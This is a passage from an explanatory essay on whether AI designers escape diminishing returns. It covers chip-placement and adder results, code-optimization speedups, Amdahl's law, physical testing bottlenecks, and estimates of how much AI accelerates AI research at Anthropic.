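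| Layout by | Score | Wire length, AlphaChip = 100 | Total signal delay beyond target (ns) | Power (W) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 100 | 1,487 | 4.57 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 87 | 3,013 | 4.51 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.15 | 81 | 868 | 4.49 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.02 | 70 | 356 | 4.43 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 78 | 322 | 4.47 | Not applicable |

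The human layout had the worst score but the best timing, while the annealing layout had the best score but the worst timing. On this circuit, a search program better at lowering the score would not have produced a better chip. To address this problem, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* recommends learning the score itself from layouts by human experts, who also consider things like power delivery.

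The differences in power are small. Cadence's program used 30% less wire than AlphaChip, but the finished circuit consumed only 3% less power.

Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), criticised an earlier version of the test. Cheng and colleagues say Google objected that they had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used too little computing power and old manufacturing processes, and might have stopped training too early. For the revised test, they started from Google's pre-trained model, trained it for twice as long as recommended and added circuits in 7-nanometre processes, and they reached the same conclusions. Annealing also beat AlphaChip on one of the added circuits, the only test circuit Google has released.

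Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at the software maker Synopsys, also reached a negative conclusion in a peer-reviewed comparison of the earlier studies.

The evidence against AlphaChip is strong for public test circuits, but it doesn't show how well AlphaChip works on Google's own processors. Google had not released all of its data and code by November 2025. The comparison may also have favoured Cadence's program, because Cheng and colleagues used that program's layout to generate each circuit's detailed design, then tested the other methods on the same design.

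The learning-based methods that followed AlphaChip are also hard to judge. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven of them, but Cheng and colleagues found that papers in this line of research usually report results only for old contest circuits and leave out the power and timing of the finished design.

### Smaller adders

Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) at the chipmaker NVIDIA had clearer success with a much smaller problem. In *PrefixRL*, they used reinforcement learning to design adders, the circuits that add two binary numbers.

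An adder must compute the carry into every position, which depends on all the lower positions. Small units each combine the carry information from two neighbouring groups of positions, and designers can choose the order in which the groups are combined. For four positions, a simple chain needs three units and three steps. A circuit that first combines positions 1 and 2, and at the same time positions 3 and 4, needs four units but only two steps, so designers trade chip area for speed. A 32-bit adder has 465 places for an optional unit, which allows up to about 10¹⁴⁰ designs.

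PrefixRL adds or removes one unit of a circuit plan at a time. After each change, design software turns the plan into a circuit of standard cells and measures its area and delay. For 64-bit adders, this took about 36 seconds per design. The search needed 500,000 steps, which took about five days with many computers working in parallel.

Roy and colleagues compared the results with textbook adders published between 1960 and 1982 and with the output of earlier search programs.

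| Adder | Area saved at the same delay, typical | Area saved, largest |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2–8% | 16.0% |
| 64-bit | 12–20% | 30.2% |

The larger savings for 64 bits suggest that earlier methods had searched this bigger set of designs less thoroughly. But the two rows use different baselines, so weaker baselines at 64 bits may explain some of the difference.

In an 8-nanometre industrial process, the adders also beat those from a commercial design program at every delay target except the shortest. These are NVIDIA's own results, and they leave out power consumption, which would have taken too long to simulate. Adders occupy only part of a chip, so if they covered 2% of its area, making them all 30% smaller would shrink the chip by 0.6%.

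As with AlphaChip, the choice of score mattered greatly. Roy and colleagues also trained a version of PrefixRL using a simple formula for area and delay instead of the design software. By that formula, its fastest adder was 11.7% smaller than the best one from simulated annealing. But after the design software turned the plans into real circuits, some older designs were both smaller and faster.

### How much faster ordinary code can run

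Automated optimization can score code directly on its running time, which is what the engineer cares about. The possible gain depends mostly on how much effort programmers have already put into making the code fast.

In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) takes a short program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers and speeds it up step by step. The computer could perform at most 836 billion operations per second, and the standard method needs about 137 billion, so it cannot finish in less than about 0.16 seconds.

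| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over the row above | Share of the machine's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| All 18 processor cores | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 1.7 | 9.2% |
| Repeatedly dividing the tables | 1.30 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
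| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand, and other refinements | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

The final version runs 53,292 times as fast as the first on the same machine, doing the same arithmetic. Most of the improvement comes from using parts of the processor that the Python program left idle and from moving less data. For instance, changing the order of the loops lets the processor read numbers stored next to each other in memory instead of jumping 4,096 places each time.

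Tiling splits the tables into blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast memory. Computing 4,096 results takes about 16.8 million memory accesses when the program works along a row, but only 0.5 million when it works on a 64-by-64 block. Leiserson found the best block size by trying several.

The first five changes made the Python program nearly 7,000 times faster, and the last four sped it up by less than another factor of eight. That left it within a factor of 2.4 of the machine's peak speed. Intel's professionally tuned library does the same task in 0.41 seconds, so someone who started from the library instead of the Python program would have gained only about 3%.

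In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argue that software, algorithms and chip architecture will have to supply much of the growth in computing performance as transistors stop shrinking. They expect these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and to diminish over time. Faster code doesn't raise the hardware's performance limit, and programmers can remove each inefficiency only once.

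### AlphaEvolve and code that experts had tuned

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, automates this kind of work with language models. An engineer supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores new versions. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. Select some of the better programs found so far.
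2. Ask a language model to modify them.
3. Run the new versions and score them.
4. Add the best correct ones to the collection.

The collection also keeps some programs that differ from the current best ones, for example in length, so that the search doesn't settle too early on variants of one design. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, but the changes are not random, because the language model has learned from existing code which changes are likely to help.

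*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) summarises two results from Google's AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also found better ways to tile the matrix multiplications used in training Google's Gemini models. The small program that does this multiplication, called a kernel, ran 23% faster on average than with tilings designed by experts.

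Both gains are tiny next to Leiserson's 53,292-fold speedup, but Google's engineers had already worked on this code and had strong reasons to make it efficient. Saving 0.7% across all of Google's data centres is also worth a great deal of money. Google supplied these figures and chose which results to announce.

A faster kernel speeds up training only in proportion to the time the kernel takes. The general rule, called Amdahl's law, is

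overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the total time spent on the improved part and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the kernel took 5% of training time, making it 23% faster would speed up training by about 0.9%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would add only 5.3%.

AlphaEvolve has also worked on matrix multiplication, a problem in pure mathematics with a known lower limit. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications, but cleverer methods need fewer. The smallest possible exponent, written ω (omega), can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries. The best proven upper limit on ω fell from about 2.376 in 1987 to 2.371 in 2024, a rate of progress that Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) calls "fairly modest".

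*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowers the limit again. The researchers wrote an optimization program, which AlphaEvolve then modified. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recalculated the final result in exact fractions because rounding errors could have made a false limit look valid. The result has no direct use in computing, since the methods behind such limits would save time only on tables far too large for any computer.

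### A test with plenty of slack

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much larger speedups, though all of its figures are the company's own. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

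A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the starting code ran at less than 2% of the best achievable speed. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs won't necessarily speed up as much.

Each model started from the same code, so comparing their results shows that automated code optimization improved greatly within a year. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because it covers only the first few hours of human work. Leiserson's example shows that experts can also find very large speedups in untuned code if they keep working. The test is therefore stronger evidence of the model's speed than of an ability to find improvements that people can't.

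The test must also stop registering progress at some point. For example, if the code could run at most 60 times faster, even a far more capable model could beat Mythos Preview by only 15%.

### Faster design and better products

Automation can improve a product, shorten its design time, or both. PrefixRL and AlphaEvolve improved the product, producing smaller adders and a faster kernel. AlphaChip is claimed to match human layouts in six hours instead of several weeks, which would mainly save design time. That advantage depends on what AlphaChip is compared with. The experts in Cheng and colleagues' test finished each layout in less than 12 hours, and Cadence's program took about 20 minutes on BlackParrot.

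Amdahl's law applies to design projects too. If floorplanning took a tenth of the time needed to develop a chip, doing it instantly would shorten the project by only a tenth. Anthropic reports a similar effect in its own work, where human review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

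Shorter design times can still lead to better products. The Google team noted in 2020 that chips take years to design, so designers of AI processors have to guess what AI models will need in two to five years. With a shorter design cycle, they could fit the chip to models that already exist.

Engineers can also use the time they save to try more designs. With the computing time AlphaChip used on BlackParrot, they could run Cadence's program about 8,000 times with different settings. If the quality of the layouts followed a bell curve, the best of 100 runs would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run, and the best of 8,000 about 3.8. The first 100 runs would therefore provide more than 60% of the improvement from all 8,000.

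## Whether a superhuman designer would escape the slowdown

Computers have found better designs for adders, antennas and bridge girders than engineers had, but people still chose the technology and how to test it. A superhuman designer is an AI system, or a group of them, that designs better or much faster than the best human engineering teams. It could go further by trying more designs, making each attempt better, finishing each round of design and testing sooner, or switching to another technology.

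### What each advantage does to the curve

| Advantage | Effect on the S-curve | Effect on the practical ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Moves further along the same curve each year | None |
| Better attempts | Makes the curve steeper against effort | None, but the designer may get closer to it |
| Shorter cycles | Compresses the same curve in time | None |
| Another technology | Starts a new curve | Can raise it |

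None of the four moves a physical ceiling, which holds for every design that meets its stated conditions.

An AI system can make more attempts because it can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a champion Go player needs at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone can copy a champion program to another computer. Copying would also relieve the burden of knowledge, because each copy would start with everything the original had learned. Branwen's *Scientific stagnation* quotes Benjamin Jones's estimate that the age at which great scientists and inventors typically began research rose from 23 to 31 over the twentieth century. However, more attempts don't prevent fishing-out. On a typical industrial learning curve, a thousand times as many attempts cut costs only tenfold.

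A designer who avoids bad options, so that each attempt is worth ten random ones, gains as much as one who makes ten times as many attempts. The learning curve stays the same, and costs fall once, by about 54%. A designer who reduces the number of interacting parts from three to two makes the curve steeper, so that a thousand times as many attempts cut costs about 32-fold. Such a designer could also escape a local optimum by working out which parts to change together.

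Shorter design cycles change when progress levels off, but not the level it reaches. If a designer works five times as fast, a curve that would have taken 50 years to flatten takes ten.

Only a change of technology can raise the practical ceiling substantially, as hollow-core fibre did by guiding light through air. A better designer might also judge more accurately when to switch technologies and avoid expensive mistakes like IBM's early work on X-ray lithography.

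### When testing takes a fifth of the time

Physics would allow machines to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, according to an illustration in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it takes a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, a transistor that switches a billion times a second can do the work of a million firings, 10,000 times as many as the neuron. This calculation leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would add much more than a thousand further steps in a row.

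At that speed, a week of human thought would take about a minute. But engineers also have to build and run prototypes, and faster thinking doesn't make metal age or chemicals react any faster. Amdahl's law therefore limits how much faster the whole project can go.

If physical testing takes 20% of a design cycle and can't be sped up, even unlimited thinking speed would make the cycle only five times as fast. The last column of the table assumes that simulation replaces half of the testing and takes no time.

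| Speed-up of thinking | Project speed-up, all testing kept | Project speed-up, half the testing replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

A designer who thinks ten times faster already gets most of the benefit of faster thinking. Beyond that, reducing the testing helps more than further increases in thinking speed.

Testing can take up about this share of a real project. A wafer of advanced chips typically spends three to five months in the factory because it goes through more than a thousand steps. A chip that takes 16 months to design and four to manufacture matches the example. If a fault in the first chips forces a second production run, manufacturing takes eight months out of 24, and the greatest possible speed-up falls to threefold. Factories can hurry a wafer by letting it skip the queues between machines, but the steps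 still take weeks.

Turbines take longer to test. Mitsubishi runs new large gas turbines in its own power station at Takasago in Japan for about 8,000 hours, or eleven months. In a five-year development programme, that would again be close to 20% of the total time.

Simulation can replace much of the testing where engineers understand the physics well. Chip designers check a circuit's logic and timing by computer and fix most of the faults they find before they order any wafers. A new transistor or material is harder to simulate because the program needs measurements that nobody has made yet. Simulations can also mislead, as one did for a metalens. A superhuman designer could write better simulations, but would still need tests to know when to trust them.

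Running tests in parallel helps engineers find only some faults sooner. Ten turbines running for 800 hours each log the same 8,000 hours as one turbine running for eleven months, and they reveal random faults about as well. But no part runs for more than 800 hours, so the test can't reveal damage that appears after 5,000 hours. Engineers also can't run tests in parallel if each one depends on the result of the last.

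Engineers can speed up ageing itself by making conditions harsher. The creep of hot metal, for example, follows a rule that two General Electric engineers, Larson and Miller, published in 1952. For many alloys under a fixed load,

temperature × (20 + log₁₀ of hours until the metal breaks)

stays roughly constant, with the temperature in kelvin. A part that would last 100,000 hours (more than eleven years) at 900°C should therefore break after about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, at 1,002°C. The shortcut fails if the hotter metal ages by a different process, for example because the particles that strengthen the alloy dissolve. A better theory of how alloys age would tell the designer which shortcuts are safe, so intelligence can reduce the testing share as well as speed up the thinking.

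### What a perfect turbine would save

The possible gain also depends on how much room is left for improvement. The best combined-cycle power stations are about 64% efficient. Assume, for the sake of the calculation, that the practical ceiling is 70%. A designer who reached it would save

1 − 64/70 = 8.6%

of the fuel, and no amount of further intelligence could save more without changing what the ceiling assumes. With the 77% ceiling calculated earlier from the temperatures of the gas, the saving would be 17%.

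The efficiency record has risen by about 2.6 percentage points a decade since 2011. At that pace, going from 64% to 70% would take 23 years. A designer working five times as fast would need less than five years, but the fuel saving would still be 8.6%. A perfect fuel cell would save about 36%, so changing the technology could in principle save about four times as much fuel as perfecting the turbine.

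### Where more intelligence might stop helping

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some problems, constraints from people, such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have too little data to choose between their many clever theories. Amodei expected most of these limits, apart from the laws of physics, to loosen over time as AI systems find ways around them, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells. He thought AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, such a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that can't be sped up takes at most a tenth of the original time.

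François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI systems' abilities, proposed a stricter limit in March 2026. The economist Noah Smith quotes him in a July 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." On this view, a mind turns information into solutions with an efficiency that can't exceed 100%, just as a lamp can't emit more energy than it receives. Chollet thinks smart people are already fairly close to the bound. He accepts that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but says people can get most of these from computers and other tools.

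Nobody has measured how far people are from such a bound, so the claim is hard to test. Even if Chollet is right, a small shortfall can matter when a task has many steps, because errors add up as losses do in a fifty-step chemical synthesis. Smith also replies that people in a team have to explain what they know to each other, and some patterns are too complicated to explain, while a computer can work with the whole pattern at once.

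Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that few real-world tasks allow AI to surpass people as decisively as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they say, chance limits accuracy, and people are already near that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

This argument is stronger for forecasting than for engineering, because an engineer can change the thing that is hard to predict. Branwen cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, nobody can forecast every flicker of a flame, but a turbine maker can shape the burner to keep the flame steady. Engineers can also sometimes calculate how far they are from the limit, and the distance varies. Some photonic devices designed by hand performed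 far worse than those designed by computer, while repeated searches suggest that the airliner wing had only a few per cent left to gain.

Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who objects that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but doesn't produce new facts. This is why testing matters so much in the fivefold example. A better designer could still choose more informative experiments, as the sugarcane breeders of Barbados did when they began selecting parent plants.

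### Hard problems and small advantages

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, bases a different argument on computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems become harder as they grow. If building a mind twice as capable is four times as hard, he reasons, an AI twice as capable as its makers could design only a mind 1.4 times as capable as they are (the square root of two), which is 70% of the AI's own capability. Improvement would then slow to a stop instead of accelerating.

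Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. He also points out that complexity theory mostly concerns exact answers in the worst case, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is a famous intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. This shows that a hard problem needn't stop a good designer, but it also supports the case for shrinking gains, because even a far better route planner could shorten that trip by less than 0.05%.

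Branwen answers that small advantages can have large consequences, especially in competition. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 3,358, and world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating had been about 2,882. Under the rating formula, the program would be expected to score about 94% of the points in a single game against a player with that rating, and to win 99.8% of five-game matches if no game is drawn. Branwen also gives the example of freight companies, which keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. If a company's profit is 3% of revenue, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises that profit by almost half.

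In these examples, the reward depends on beating a rival. A manufacturer whose turbine is 66% efficient might take most orders from one whose turbine is 64% efficient, but its customers would burn only 3% less fuel. A superhuman designer could therefore dominate an industry while hardly improving its best product, so even small improvements could have large economic effects.

### How far the designer could improve

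An AI designer is itself a technology and has its own limits. In *Scientific stagnation*, Branwen considers the S-curve view one of the most plausible reasons to doubt that AI will transform the world beyond recognition. But he notes that human brains have hardly changed in 1,500 years, whereas engineers can redesign an AI system. AI might therefore start a new S-curve that flattens at a much higher level, as LEDs did after filament bulbs.

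Forethought has tried to estimate how much higher. It measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is the amount of computation that would produce the same results without better software.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind | About 2 | Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | About 6 in total | About ten bits erased per operation |
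| Software | About 12 | Brains show part of what is possible |
| Making more chips, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power multiplies energy supply 3,000-fold |

Forethought bases its software estimate on the human brain, which it assumes performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. It assumes that training an AI model two generations after GPT-4 would take 10²⁹ operations, or 100,000 times as many. If each operation is equally useful in both, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have produced the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

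The existence of brains gives some support to the first five orders of magnitude, though the comparison depends on how much computation the future model needs. If 10²⁷ operations are enough, the gap shrinks from five orders to three. The other seven orders of magnitude rest largely on a judgement about what better data and algorithms could achieve. Nobody has derived them from a law of physics, as Carnot derived the limit on engine efficiency.

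Forethought warns that even without human constraints, diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit, as they did in chips. A trillionfold improvement in AI software wouldn't change the physical limits of a turbine or a lamp. It would produce a designer that reaches those limits sooner and is perhaps better at finding technologies to replace turbines and lamps.

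### Useful without being much smarter

Smith takes a position between the two camps. He thinks people may already be near the limit in some kinds of thinking, but that AI could still greatly raise productivity because it combines human-like intelligence with the strengths of computers.

This is partly because a company can build more computers but can't quickly train more engineers. Smith also expects AI to help with knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the most advanced lithography machines, so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody at Zeiss knows the whole process, because it depends on small tricks spread among many employees. He suggests that AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors, propose changes and test them one after another.

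He gives no evidence that this works on a factory floor. If it did, factories would make more and better attempts, and weaker firms would probably gain the most. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues that many new ideas from AI might not raise economic growth much if ideas spread poorly between firms. Helping lagging firms catch up would address that problem, but it would raise the average product more than the best one.

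Smith's most speculative suggestion is that some parts of nature, such as turbulence and plasma, follow "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp but which a computer could use. The neural network that learned to predict how metal patterns behave on radio chips is a modest example. Such laws could lead to designs that people would never have considered, perhaps including successor technologies, but the same physical ceilings would still apply.

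### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best measurements of how AI affects the pace of research come from AI companies, where AI systems help develop their successors. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the normal pace, meaning two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI.

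Six weeks later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The table gives the assessment's main estimates, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

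| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Overall pace of improvement | About twice as fast (1.3 to 3) |
| Share of the speed-up that comes from AI | About 80% |
| Productivity reported by staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI |

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. These results don't necessarily contradict the system card. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace, which is less than double. METR's data also included three internal models more capable than any the public had seen.

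The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own productivity poorly. In a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer.

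Whether Anthropic has passed its threshold also depends on how one measures it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already passed it by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless lean towards thinking they had not. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on forecasts about future models, which the public can't check, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

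### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Even a doubling would not mean that AI research has escaped diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour a doubling requires. (She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) AI models improve through both better algorithms and more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

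rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If the computation available for experiments stays the same, discovering algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess is that the required labour is now about ten times what it would be without AI. Ten times the labour for twice the progress means that each unit of labour achieves a fifth as much as before.

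Cotra's formula and Amdahl's law give similar answers at present but very different ones for a much faster designer. Ten times as much labour raises the rate of discovery 3.2-fold by her formula, close to the 3.6-fold speed-up in the example with 20% testing, so data from a tenfold increase can't show which is right. With 10,000 times as much labour, her formula gives a 100-fold increase, while Amdahl's law gives only a fivefold one. The results diverge because her formula assumes that enough thought can always extract more from the same experiments, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that some experiments are indispensable.

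Cotra says a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In June, Anthropic considered that its exponential curves might turn out to be S-curves, but according to The Decoder it thought this unlikely because no flattening was visible. That is weak evidence against an S-curve, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks almost exponential.

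AI research is also an unusually favourable case for an automated designer. Most of its experiments are computations that take hours or weeks and need no factory, and computers can score the results. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for turbines, lamps or chip manufacturing, and one would be hard to obtain quickly. If AI doubled the rate at which the turbine efficiency record rises, the record would gain an extra quarter of a percentage point a year. A plant's gross and net efficiency differ by about a point, so comparisons that mix the two could hide the effect for about four years.
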